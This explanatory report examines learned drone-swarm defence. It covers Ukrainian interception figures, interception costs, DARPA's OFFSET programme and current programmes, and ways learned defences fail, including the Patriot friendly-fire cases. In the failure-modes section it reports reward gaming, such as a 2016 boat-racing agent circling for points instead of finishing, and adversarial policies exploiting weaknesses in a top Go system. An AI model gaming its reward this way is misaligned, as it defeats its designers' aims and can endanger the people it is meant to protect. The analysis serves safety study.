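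The jets fly at around 400 km/h, or 111 metres per second, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). Ukrainian long-range drones cruise at about 150 km/h. If a radar detects a drone 20 km away, the defence has eight minutes to respond to the slower type and three to respond to the jet. Allen's simulated interceptors flew at no more than 80 metres per second, slower than the jets, and never faced an attacker faster than themselves.

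Decoys complicate the count further. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds and 4,455 slower drones, including Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiya decoys. Subtracting the jet-powered Shaheds from the armed forces' total of 4,859 Shaheds leaves about 2,200 conventional ones. If both offices count in the same way, about half of the slower drones that Ukraine stopped were not Shaheds. A method that chooses targets has to handle this mix, but only Palmas's allocation study, of those above, models uncertain readings of a drone's payload.

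The best-documented total is larger but less relevant to swarms. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports 408,000 hits between January and 22 October, each with a video that officials checked. Only about 35,000 of these were on Shahed-type drones, and the rest were on other fixed-wing drones and multirotors. The success rate cannot be calculated without the number of drones launched.

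### Massed drones and coordinated drones

These figures do not show that the attacking drones coordinated with each other in flight. Withington, the RUSI analyst, described the attacks on Russia as "a game of averages". The Ukrainian armed forces say Russia changes routes and altitudes and combines strike drones with decoys and missiles, but planners can arrange all of that before launch. A group that coordinates in flight would react to events, for example by sending another drone to a target when the first one fails.

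The number of hits alone can't establish whether drones coordinated. If each of 200 drones had an independent 10% chance of getting through, a defender would expect about 20 hits a night, with a standard deviation of about 4. A much higher number might be a sign of coordination, but it might also result from bad weather, a radar out of action or overloaded defences.

There is some evidence that drones coordinate in Ukraine, mostly on strike missions. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe software that uses each drone's location, payload and chances of survival to work out which is best placed to continue a mission, while a human operator confirms the target. They say software from one company, Swarmer, has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They write as developers of such systems, and they don't give the number of drones per mission or how often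 the drones divided tasks. Tollast could therefore also be right that swarms have not appeared in Ukraine on any meaningful scale, if most of those missions involved one drone or a few. Fink and Westlake describe task division and navigation under jamming but do not mention reinforcement learning.

### What an interception costs

Neither side's tallies include a cost per interception, and the Ukrainian ones do not break interceptions down by weapon, so outsiders cannot calculate the true average. If Ukraine had used one missile for each of October's 4,859 interceptions, it would have spent nearly $1.5 billion at CSIS's price of $300,000 per missile. At CSIS's price of $20,000 to $50,000 per Shahed, the 6,473 drones would have cost Russia between $130 million and $320 million, though the jet-powered ones probably cost more.

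For an interceptor that costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per interception is c/p. A $5,000 interceptor drone that succeeds half the time therefore costs $10,000 per interception, and it would still undercut a $20,000 attacker at any success rate above 25%. (These are invented figures for the interceptor, and they leave out crews and radars.) Sending n interceptors at once changes the cost to

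n·c / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With two of these interceptors, the chance of stopping the attacker rises from 50% to 75%, and the cost per interception rises to about $13,300. A defender with enough time can send one, check the result, and send the second only if the first misses. The chance is again 75%, but the average cost per interception stays at $10,000. Fast attackers leave no time for that check, so they make defence more expensive even when each interceptor is just as likely to hit.

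Better allocation of interceptors could save money by avoiding needless second shots. But the value of what the drone threatens also matters, so a defender may sensibly spend $300,000 to stop a $20,000 drone that is about to hit a power station.

### OFFSET

Early papers on learned swarm defence partly motivate their work by citing OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the programme's purpose as letting small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. In one exercise, up to 250 robots had the mission to "seize key urban terrain" within eight city blocks over four to six hours (DARPA, 2019). This is an attack on a place, which is nearly the opposite of what the defending swarms in the simulations have to do.

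Two contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, each built a complete system and tested it at a series of military training sites. The final experiment took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. Janes had reported beforehand that each company would try to have one operator control more than 200 drones, but C4ISRNet's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports that one Northrop operator controlled 174 vehicles and one Raytheon operator controlled 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. In roughly 20 minutes, Northrop's swarm found about 600 of the markers that DARPA had placed around the site.

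Operators chose tactics from a library that people had written in advance, rather than flying the vehicles themselves, and the software assigned the tasks. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) explains that in Raytheon's system a dispatcher sends each task to the nearest free vehicle with the right equipment, and the vehicle then plans its own path. A common tactic used five aircraft to inspect a building, four for its sides and one for its roof. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that Northrop's vehicles bid for tasks. A later auction system let vehicles that had lost contact with the commander get tasks through their neighbours.

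Sending the nearest free vehicle works well enough for inspecting buildings, but it can waste time in an interception. In the earlier example with two defenders and two attackers, a dispatcher that starts with attacker A sends defender 1, the nearer one, and leaves defender 2 to fly 8 km to attacker B. The flights total 10 km. The other pairing totals 9 km, and its longer flight is 6 km instead of 8 km.

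Launching was itself a problem. The Raytheon team, which brought 183 vehicles after planning for at least 250, kept them 5 metres apart on the ground because satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres. At that spacing, the 139 aircraft in its fleet would need a square about 55 metres wide. Aircraft whose path was blocked had to hover while they planned again, which drained batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. A defence that launches everything at an alarm would have less time to deal with such delays than a reconnaissance mission does. One company showed an automatic hangar for up to 80 drones, but Taranta and colleagues point out that its two rooftop pads would become congested if many drones had to leave together. If each launch took ten seconds from each pad, 80 drones would need almost seven minutes, and a jet-powered Shahed flies more than 40 km in that time.

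The phrase "one operator" also omits most of the people involved. The Northrop team had 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles: a commander, an operator, a health engineer, a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff and a network engineer from another company.

The scenario included no attacking swarm. Coded markers represented hostile people and explosives, and some could disable a vehicle that came too close. An earlier project was closer to swarm defence. Taranta and colleagues recount that Timothy Chung, who later ran OFFSET, and his colleagues flew fifty aircraft controlled by two operators, and that a follow-up pitted two such swarms against each other.

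Reinforcement learning had a minor role in OFFSET. DARPA (2019) invited proposals to use artificial intelligence to discover new swarm tactics in the programme's simulators. Charles River Analytics' *Human-Robot Collaboration* describes one project from that round, which used meta-reinforcement learning, a method that trains a learner on many variants of a task so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The company explains the approach but gives no results, and the published accounts of the final experiment describe pre-written tactics, not learned ones. After that experiment, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) reported that DARPA had announced no timetable for fielding the system. Soldiers were to try it next at an army exercise.

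### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

Below, an item counts as announced if there is a plan, request or budget for it, demonstrated if it has worked in a trial, and fielded if units use it in service.

The US Air Force has so far only announced its base-security swarm, and companies had until 21 October 2026 to respond. Contractors would have to demonstrate a swarm that can monitor and defend a perimeter with its own visual and thermal cameras, using the same software for launches from aircraft and for patrols around a base. The Air Force skipped the usual feasibility phase on the grounds that private companies had already shown that AI can coordinate several drones. Much of the published description concerns monitoring, and it does not explain how the drones would stop an attacker. It mentions AI throughout but not reinforcement learning.

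Other American work on base defence is at a more basic stage. White (2026), in *Final denial*, reports that a task force at Hurlburt Field in Florida held a live-fire demonstration of layered defences against small drones in August 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Battle Lab' to Produce SOPs for Air Base Counter-Drone Defense* (2026) describes monthly exercises meant to produce operating plans for bases in the United States by the end of the year. Replicator 2, a Pentagon initiative to buy counter-drone systems, would fund a joint defensive network at priority bases, according to the same magazine's *Air Force Seeks Fivefold Funding Hike for Mobile Base Defense Tech*. Shephard Media's *US Air Force is eyeing cost-effective automated counter-drone solutions* reports that the Air Force's research laboratory has also asked industry for affordable automated systems. DARPA is looking for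 groups of drones that a fully autonomous container would store, launch and recover, according to The War Zone's *Drone Swarms Packed Into Unassuming Containers Sought By DARPA*. That would address the launch problem that OFFSET ran into. None of these accounts mentions reinforcement learning.

In January 2025, Sweden demonstrated a swarm of ten quadcopters that sent video to soldiers on the ground. One operator assigns the swarm's tasks, for instance from a mobile phone, using software that the aircraft maker Saab helped to design. The swarm's job is surveillance, and the Swedish description mentions AI for image analysis but not for tactics.

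Britain's 2026 Defence Investment Plan sets aside £5 billion for military drones, more than £5 billion for military AI and £1.8 billion for a "Digital Targeting Web", according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group critical of these programmes. The announced totals don't show how much, if any, will go to swarms that defend against other swarms. Fink and Westlake argue that NATO countries have the drones and sensors but have not built coordinated autonomy into their doctrine, purchasing and training.

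The clearest public link between reinforcement learning and a defending swarm is in Luxembourg. The University of Luxembourg's *Collaborative drone swarms for airspace protection* (2025) describes a research group that trains drones to help human operators intercept, contain and escort hostile drones. The group uses multi-objective reinforcement learning, which keeps goals such as coverage and battery life separate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adds them into one score.

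Suppose a swarm can learn three ways to patrol. The first scores 10 for coverage and 0 for battery life, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. If a designer gives coverage a weight w and battery life a weight 1 − w, the swarm will never learn the third patrol, because its weighted score is always 4 and one of the other two always scores at least 5. Yet the third is the only patrol that scores above 0 on both goals. A method that keeps the goals separate can present all three for the operator to choose from. The group tests its methods in simulation and then on small drones indoors. It describes its work on airspace defence as in progress, so this counts as announced research.

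Interceptor drones are in use in Ukraine. The official tallies do not record how they are controlled, but van Hamersveld and colleagues note that people still fly the fixed-wing ones manually.

The best public evidence on China is academic, such as the two-layer learners from Beihang University. C4ISRNet also carried a report in July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had used American AI models to train defence systems. This suggests interest in AI but is not evidence of any particular method of swarm defence.

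Some simulators for training against swarms train people or test equipment. *Rocket One launches Swarm Stage AI for US military C-UAS training* (Singsit, 2026) reports the launch of one for American forces. In a related effort with real drones, AFWERX, the US Air Force's innovation arm, paid a company $521,150 in 2023 to use swarms to look for weaknesses in bases' counter-drone defences. Other simulators train software, including Australia's ARES, which is explicitly for reinforcement learning.

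| Item | Status | What directs the drones, on the public evidence | Reinforcement learning documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET | Demonstrated, 2021 | Pre-written tactics, automatic assignment | Only in a side project in simulators |
| US Air Force base-security swarm | Announced, 2026 | Unspecified AI | No |
| DARPA container drones | Announced | Unspecified autonomy | No |
| Swedish swarm | Demonstrated, 2025 | One operator assigns tasks | No |
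| British drone and AI spending | Announced, 2026 | Unspecified | No |
| Luxembourg's defending swarms | Announced, 2025 | Learned policies, in simulation and indoors | Yes |
| Ukrainian interceptor drones | Fielded | Human pilots, at least in part | No |
| Swarmer's software in Ukraine | Fielded, by its developers' account | Software divides tasks, operator confirms targets | No |
| Swarm Stage AI | Announced, 2026 | Unspecified AI, for training people | No |

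### The distance to a fielded defence, and what secrecy hides

None of these accounts documents a fielded defence in which a learned policy steers a swarm. Published experiments also fall far short of wartime conditions. In contests between real machines, learned policies have controlled at most three a side, while Russia launched an average of about 209 Shahed-type drones a day in October 2026. The fastest indoor pursuer flew at about 5 metres per second, less than a twentieth of a jet-powered Shahed's speed. Those contests mostly relied on motion-capture systems, which cities do not have. A public demonstration of such a defence would need several learned interceptors flying outdoors, using their own sensors, against uncooperative attackers. Van Hamersveld and colleagues have done part of this with a single aircraft.

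Armed forces may have gone further without publishing it. They announce budgets, requests for proposals and successful demonstrations, but rarely publish the control software, and failed trials may never be made public. The word "AI" doesn't identify the method either, because a company could use it for a network that learned to divide targets in simulation, a camera that recognises drones, or an auction like the one in OFFSET.

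The American requests are weak evidence that no such system is in service there. An air force that already had a learned swarm guarding its bases would have less reason to ask small companies for a prototype or to spend 2026 working out basic procedures. But a classified programme could be running at the same time, and the people writing the public requests might not know about it. In Ukraine, the systems are in daily use, but how they work is private. A learned policy could have chosen which drone went where in some of Swarmer's 100,000 missions, and the published account does not give enough detail to tell.

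## How learned swarm defence can fail in operation

No learned defensive swarm has been documented in service, so evidence of how one might fail comes from simulations, a few indoor tests and accident reports on other systems, including missile batteries that classified targets automatically and a fleet of display drones. Those systems did not learn, but several of their faults could occur just as easily in a learned system.

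### Rewards that leave things out

A reinforcement learning program maximises the reward it receives, even when that reward is a poor description of what its designers want. Researchers call this problem reward misspecification. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on the score of a boat-racing game, and the boat circled a lagoon hitting the same targets without ever finishing the race.

The obvious choice in swarm defence is to reward defenders for eliminating attackers quickly, as the first of Demir and Ure's two rewards does. Suppose each interception earns 1 point, multiplied by 0.99 for every time step that has passed. Catching an attacker at step 3 above a hospital then earns 0.970, while catching it at step 5 above an empty field earns 0.951. Because the reward doesn't account for falling debris, a well-trained policy will choose the hospital every time, even though the difference is tiny.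 Most of the simulations also contain no friendly aircraft, so policies trained in them cannot learn to avoid such aircraft.

A policy trained in a simulation that ends with the first wave can learn to keep no interceptors in reserve, because the chance of a second wave is in effect zero. For example, ten interceptors, each with a 50% chance of success, might face five attackers. Sending two at each attacker stops 3.75 on average, while sending one at each stops 2.5 and leaves five interceptors in reserve. If a second wave of five arrives, those five stop another 2.5 on average. Holding them back therefore stops more attackers on average whenever the chance of a second wave is above 50%. Demir and Ure tested two waves, but both were in view from the start.

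When a reward leaves something out, designers usually add a term for it. *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction* (Panda and Guo, 2025) does this for a single drone flying between moving obstacles. The original reward favoured the shortest path, which tends to run close to an obstacle, so Panda and Guo defined a threat zone around each obstacle and penalised paths that crossed it. However, designers can only add terms for problems they have thought of, and they must choose a weight for each new term.

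For friendly aircraft the weight is a life-and-death decision. If stopping an attacker earns 1 point and hitting a friend costs C, a policy that maximises its average reward attacks whenever the chance p that the target is friendly satisfies

p < 1 / (1 + C)

With C at 100, it attacks only when that chance is below a threshold of just under 1%. With C at 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and a policy that is rarely that certain may let real attackers through. Instead of choosing C, designers can choose a limit on expected harm and train the policy to do as well as it can within that limit.

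### Situations unlike training

A trained network produces an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and the output may contain no indication that it is a guess. Engineers call a mismatch between training data and operational inputs distribution shift.

A policy can fail when real attackers fly faster than the simulated ones it trained against. Suppose it has to send defenders to where an attacker will be in ten seconds, but its inputs omit the attacker's speed, as Demir and Ure's do. If its simulated attackers flew at about 50 metres per second, it will have learned to aim about 500 metres ahead. A jet-powered Shahed covers 1,110 metres in ten seconds, so the defenders would arrive more than 600 metres behind it.

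Decoys cause a shift that is harder to notice, because every single drone may look familiar while the mixture has changed. Suppose a sensor reports "armed" for 80% of armed drones and for 30% of decoys, and that one simulated attacker in five was a decoy. The chance that a drone is armed then depends on the mixture as well as on the reading:

| Sensor reading | Chance that the drone is armed, 20% decoys | Chance that the drone is armed, 50% decoys |
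|---|---|---|
| "Armed" | 91% | 73% |
| "Decoy" | 53% | 22% |

A policy trained on the first mixture learns to fire interceptors even at drones classified as decoys, since more than half of them are armed. Against the second mixture, it wastes four out of five of those interceptors. A policy trained on many decoys would make a worse mistake, learning to ignore drones classified as decoys and continuing to ignore them when half were armed. In Ukraine, where the share of jet-powered Shaheds rose sharply within months in 2026, a mixture fixed in training could go out of date before the system reached its users.

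Varying the mixture of attacks in training helps, and so does giving the policy a current estimate of that mixture, but neither prepares it for a kind of attack that the designers did not imagine. Training for faulty sensing has the same limit. Panda and Guo point out that most robust training prepares a policy for disturbances of a fixed or bounded size, and that performance often degrades when the disturbance is new or keeps changing.

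### Opponents that look for weak points

Some unfamiliar situations arise by chance, but an opponent can also search for them. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, reports that a program trained only to find a top Go system's weaknesses beat it in more than 97% of games, even though human amateurs could beat that program. Follow-up work in 2024 tried three ways of fixing the weaknesses, but newly trained opponents overcame all of them. A system's strong average performance against ordinary opponents is therefore little evidence of how it will perform in the worst case.

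Drone policies are trained far less thoroughly than Go programs, so they may also be vulnerable to attackers who practise against them. The results of Llanes and colleagues, whose attackers practised against fixed defences, also suggest this. Real attackers would have fewer chances to practise, since they cannot replay a defence millions of times. But they could study records of a defence that behaves the same way every night, and a captured drone may hold a copy of the policy.

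Panda and Guo propose training several policies and switching between them. During training, an adversary controls part of every action:

action = (1 − α) · policy's command + α · adversary's command

With α at 0.2, if the policy commands a right turn at 10 degrees a second and the adversary commands a left turn at the same rate, the drone turns right at 6 degrees a second. Training with different values of α produces policies prepared for different amounts of interference.

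In flight, a program tallies each policy's recent successes and failures. Older entries count for less. With a fading factor of 0.9 per step, a success ten steps ago counts about a third as much as a new one. The program then draws a plausible success rate for each policy at random from its tally and uses the policy with the highest draw. A policy with few trials has an uncertain rate, so it still gets an occasional turn. In simulations with manipulated sensor readings, this method, called discounted Thompson sampling, produced shorter paths and more flights without conflicts than robust policies that did not adapt.

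Panda and Guo also analyse its regret, the total shortfall compared with having flown the best policy all along, and conclude that in the long run the sampler settles on the best policy in the set. In defence, the set may contain no good policy for a new attack. There may also be too few attempts to find the best policy, because the program learns from failures and a defender may survive only one. The tests involved a single drone avoiding obstacles, with no swarm to stop.

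### Losing radio contact and satellite positioning

Defending drones need to know where they are, where the attackers are and what the other defenders are doing, and they usually get much of this information by radio. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a survey, divides deliberate interference into jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, and deception, which imitates a legitimate signal. Terrain and weather also weaken signals, and drones in a dense swarm interfere with each other. Yang and colleagues add that the swarm's own interference is hard to tell from an enemy's. A swarm that is jamming itself should transmit less, while raising the power can help against an outside jammer.

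Many of the countermeasures in the survey also use reinforcement learning, for instance to choose channels or transmission power. According to the survey, these methods take a long time to train, which conflicts with the need to react at once, and perform poorly against unknown kinds of jamming. Adding a learned radio to a learned defence therefore adds a second policy that can also perform poorly in unfamiliar situations.

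A different approach is to need no radio at all. Silveria, Marques de Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments*, had three palm-sized quadcopters protect a moving ground vehicle without satellite positioning or any messages between drones. The method uses no reinforcement learning. The defenders circle the vehicle, and each adjusts its turning speed according to the drones on either side of it:

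turning speed = normal speed + k · (1/b − 1/a)

Here a is the angle to the drone ahead, b the angle to the drone behind and k a positive constant. Three evenly spaced drones are 120 degrees apart, so the two fractions cancel. If the drone ahead is 60 degrees away and the one behind is 180, the term in brackets is negative and the drone slows down until the gaps even out. The circle re-forms by itself when a drone drops out, because no drone has a numbered place in it.

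Each drone estimated the vehicle's position and speed from noisy relative measurements, using Kalman filters, which combine predicted movement with each new reading. The typical error was 3 to 4 centimetres. Spacing was less accurate, with angular gaps of 60 to 180 degrees, but the drones never came closer to each other than half a metre. When a fourth quadcopter approached within 3.5 metres, the defenders left the vehicle and encircled it. When the fourth quadcopter came within a metre of the vehicle, they closed in on it but stopped short of a collision to protect the equipment.

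This shows that a small formation can hold together without messages, which is useful evidence for a fallback. It is weaker evidence about sensing, because the measurements came from a motion-capture system, with noise added afterwards. They also covered every direction with no obstructions, and the positions had no noise during the approach to the attacker. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.36 metres per second.

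Silveria and colleagues leave scenarios with several attackers to future work. The lack of messages between defenders would do the most harm in these scenarios, because the defenders could not agree on who takes which attacker. A fixed rule for assigning attackers would help only if every drone saw the same situation, which separate noisy sensors do not ensure.

False positions do more damage than missing ones when drones rely on each other. Suppose each drone in a line keeps to the midpoint between its two neighbours, and one drone reports a position 20 metres from its true one. The drones beside it move 10 metres out of place, and their other neighbours then begin to shift too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, warn that a navigation error can spread through coordination in this way until the whole mission fails.

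One remedy is to have the drones check each other's reported positions. Each drone measures its distance to its neighbours and compares it with the distance implied by the reports. If two drones report being 100 metres apart but measure 160, at least one report is wrong. Neighbours with consistent reports then serve as reference points for locating the suspect drone. Because the check only compares drones with each other, it can miss an error shared by the whole swarm.

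Wang, Yang and colleagues also address drones that an enemy has taken over. A swarm manager mixes small test tasks with real ones and updates its trust in each drone from the results. Suppose the manager initially gives a drone a 95% probability of being sound, and that sound drones finish a test late 10% of the time and compromised ones 50%. One late finish lowers that probability to 79%, and a second lowers it to 43%. A sound drone with a weak battery would produce the same record, so the manager may exclude drones that are damaged but not compromised. The tests also take up flying time during an attack.

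### One fault in every drone

Interceptors running copies of one network share its mistakes, whereas human pilots make different mistakes at different moments. A single swarm-level policy commands all the interceptors at once, so one mistake can affect the whole defence.

Suppose each of twenty defenders has a 5% chance of misjudging an attack. If their errors are independent, an average of one defender errs per attack, and five or more err in only about one attack in 400. If one shared fault causes all the errors, the average is still one, but all twenty err together in one attack out of twenty. The average interception rate is the same in both cases, so a test that reports only averages would not reveal the difference. Real swarms would fall somewhere in between, because drones with identical networks still receive different sensor data. Errors by human crews are not fully independent either,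 since crews share training and doctrine.

The best-documented shared failure of a real swarm involved neither learning nor an enemy. On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 identical drones for a light show over Melbourne's harbour and lost 427 of them in the water. According to the ATSB (2025), Australia's transport accident investigator, the wind passed the drones' published limit shortly after launch and later reached more than twice that limit. Since every drone had the same limit, the swarm had no sturdier drones that could keep flying. The pilot's computer displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm, and the pilot did not know it was there. The ATSB's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) recommends effective checklists and better knowledge of what the system can show.

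For learned systems, the matching remedy is to vary how the drones are controlled. A defender could give some drones differently trained policies, or keep some under a simple written rule, so that one weakness does not disable all of them. The drawback is that drones trained together cooperate better than drones trained separately. Policies trained in the same simulator may also share its errors, however much their networks differ.

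### Mistaken identity

In most of the simulations, the policy receives the two swarms as separate lists or densities, so it never has to identify which drones are hostile. Silveria and colleagues judge hostility by position alone, so their swarm would close in on a friendly drone bringing supplies to the vehicle. Real defenders have to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones while both are in the air.

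The most thoroughly investigated case is the American Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. FlightGlobal (2004) lists three incidents. On 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 25 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot. Patriot is not a learned system, and a crew launched the missile at the Tornado, but software had classified the aircraft.

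The battery's radar showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the mistake to several faults. The software's criteria for such missiles were based on the many types found worldwide, so they were broader than the threat from Iraq required. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification query, and the transponder that should have replied had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

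The crew had about a minute to decide. The board of inquiry found that the aircraft would probably have been classified differently if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. But Patriot crews had learned to engage early and to trust the system. A reward for fast elimination would teach a network the same habit, with no instructor to ask to reconsider it. The crew followed the rules in force, so a policy that had learned to obey those rules perfectly would also have fired.

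The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents and found general causes. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than it suited this war, in which nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and probably stopped every one, so the automation worked well on the task it was built for.

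With those numbers, even a good classifier can be dangerous. If it mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so 82% of its alarms would be wrong. In a test with equal numbers of friendly aircraft and missiles, the same classifier would look almost perfect. As with decoys, the mixture shifts between test and operation, but here the mistakes kill friendly aircrew.

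*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an Army briefing that advised crews to operate Patriot manually and avoid "autonomous fire units". In both official accounts, "autonomous" describes batteries working without a link to headquarters. A swarm that lost radio contact would be in the same position. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator control, better identification and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommendations included an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

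The same factors appear in later cases involving systems that rely more on people. Just before midnight UTC on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea and hit one of the jets. The ship's group had just shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Navy's inquiry, described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), found that the data link between ships and aircraft had been out for about three hours that evening and that the identification system had been failing for weeks. The team wrongly believed that both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The officer on watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

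In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian missile and drone attacks. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a piloted Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles, so the case is weak evidence about automation. On 4 December 2026 another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, again after drone and missile threats. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, writes that the investigation is still open.

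On 25 February 2026 the US military used a laser to destroy a drone in Texas that belonged to the US border agency (Altman and Newdick, 2026). Earlier that month, border officers had reportedly fired the same type of weapon at a presumed cartel drone that turned out to be a party balloon. A senator asked three inspectors general to investigate, citing doubts about coordination between agencies (Reuters, 2026). A defence against drone swarms would constantly have to tell its own drones from the attackers', which may look much alike, and there may be hundreds of both.

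### What testing can establish

Testing finds faults that nobody predicted. In a US Navy trial in July 2025, a drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck (Reuters). A simulation might easily have left out both the stall and the collision.

Showing that a fault is rare takes many trials. If a failure happens with probability f in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, testers need about 3/f trials without a failure. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. Showing in advance that the rate was no higher than that would have taken about 61,000 flights without a friendly aircraft being shot down, which is more flights than there were in the whole war.

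Rare faults are harder to find by testing in a swarm, because identical drones can share a fault, so one flight of 100 drones does not count as 100 independent trials. If a shared fault appears in one attack in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 whole-swarm engagements to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Simulators can run that many, but they can reveal only the faults they reproduce. Retraining can also make a network forget cases it used to handle, so testers would have to rerun those cases after every update.

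### Filters, proofs and fallback rules

A safety filter stands between the policy and the motors. It lets each command through unless the command would break a written limit, in which case it substitutes the nearest command that does not. One common kind, the control barrier function, uses a quantity h that must stay above zero. If h is a defender's distance from a corridor reserved for friendly aircraft, the filter enforces

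dh/dt ≥ −α·h

If α is 0.1 per second, a defender 1,000 metres from the corridor may approach it at up to 100 metres per second. At 200 metres the limit is 20 metres per second, and at the edge it is zero, so the defender never enters. This holds regardless of how the policy was trained or how large its network is, which makes filters attractive for systems that nobody can inspect in full.

The filter's guarantee depends on an accurate position estimate and on the drone's ability to brake. If the estimate is wrong by 300 metres, the defender can be inside the corridor while the filter calculates that it is outside. In this example the drone must also be able to brake at 10 m/s², or it cannot meet the limit. In a dense swarm each drone has to keep its distance from many others, and a drone hemmed in on all sides may have no permitted command left. The filter also enforces only the constraints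 its designers specified. If the system has labelled a friendly aircraft as an attacker, a filter that relies on the same label will not intervene.

Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some range. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of prototype networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, for example that a network would never output "clear" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden units. Each hidden unit is either on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, about 10⁹⁰, and the software has to rule most of them out in large groups. The computation required can grow exponentially with the number of units.

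Palmas's target-choosing network, with two shared layers of 64 units, is small enough that size alone might not prevent a proof about a single decision. It is harder to prove that a site survives hundreds of decisions in a row against an opponent who chooses the inputs, because that proof needs a model of the opponent. A rule such as "never attack a friendly aircraft" cannot even be stated for a network whose inputs do not include which aircraft are friendly.

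Fallback rules take over when the learned policy should not be trusted. The simplest rules check known limits. In Melbourne, a wind-speed alarm would have warned the pilot before the worst losses. Such checks miss situations in which every reading is normal but the combination is new. The fallback also has to be safe. Almost 400 of the Melbourne drones lost contact while the fleet was loitering, and most of them came down in the harbour. In the Navy trial, the stalled boat became an obstacle. A defending drone drains its battery if it hovers and leaves a gap in the defence if it lands.

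The fallback that investigators recommend most often is handing control to a person, and the law may require human judgement anyway, but a person may take too long to act. The Gettysburg's group went five minutes without ordering a cease-fire, and a jet-powered Shahed flies about 33 km in that time. A psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s writes in a paper for CNAS (2017) that the system has had semi-automatic and automatic modes from the start, and that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic mode. A saturation attack by drones puts the same pressure on a defence, possibly with friendly aircraft still in the air, so commanders would have to decide beforehand who may switch modes and what information that person needs to do it in time.

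## Human control, law and use of the same methods for attack

How much a person can control a defence depends on how long the attack lasts. In the arena that Palmas simulates, the drones start about 125 metres from the nearest zone centre, and the fastest fly at 30 metres per second, so the first arrive in about 4 seconds. Each of the four effectors can fire again half a second after its last shot. If none of them loses time turning, the defence needs eight target choices a second, or about 33 before the first drones arrive.

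At that pace an operator could hardly check each recommendation, as Palmas intends. If a trained operator needs two seconds to read a recommendation, check it and press a button, that operator can clear two of the 33 choices. Keeping all four effectors busy would take 16 operators, and each approval would still delay its shot by two seconds. An operator working alone would have to press the button every eighth of a second to keep up, which leaves no time to check the recommendations.

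The arena is very small, and a longer warning changes the result. A jet-powered Shahed detected by radar 20 km away takes three minutes to arrive. An operator could spend a minute on one such drone and still have time to send an interceptor. If fifty arrive in the same three minutes, the operator has 3.6 seconds for each. The case against having an operator approve every shot therefore depends on saturation and late detection, and it is much weaker for the outer layers of a defence than for the guns beside the power station.

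### Control by area, time limit or veto

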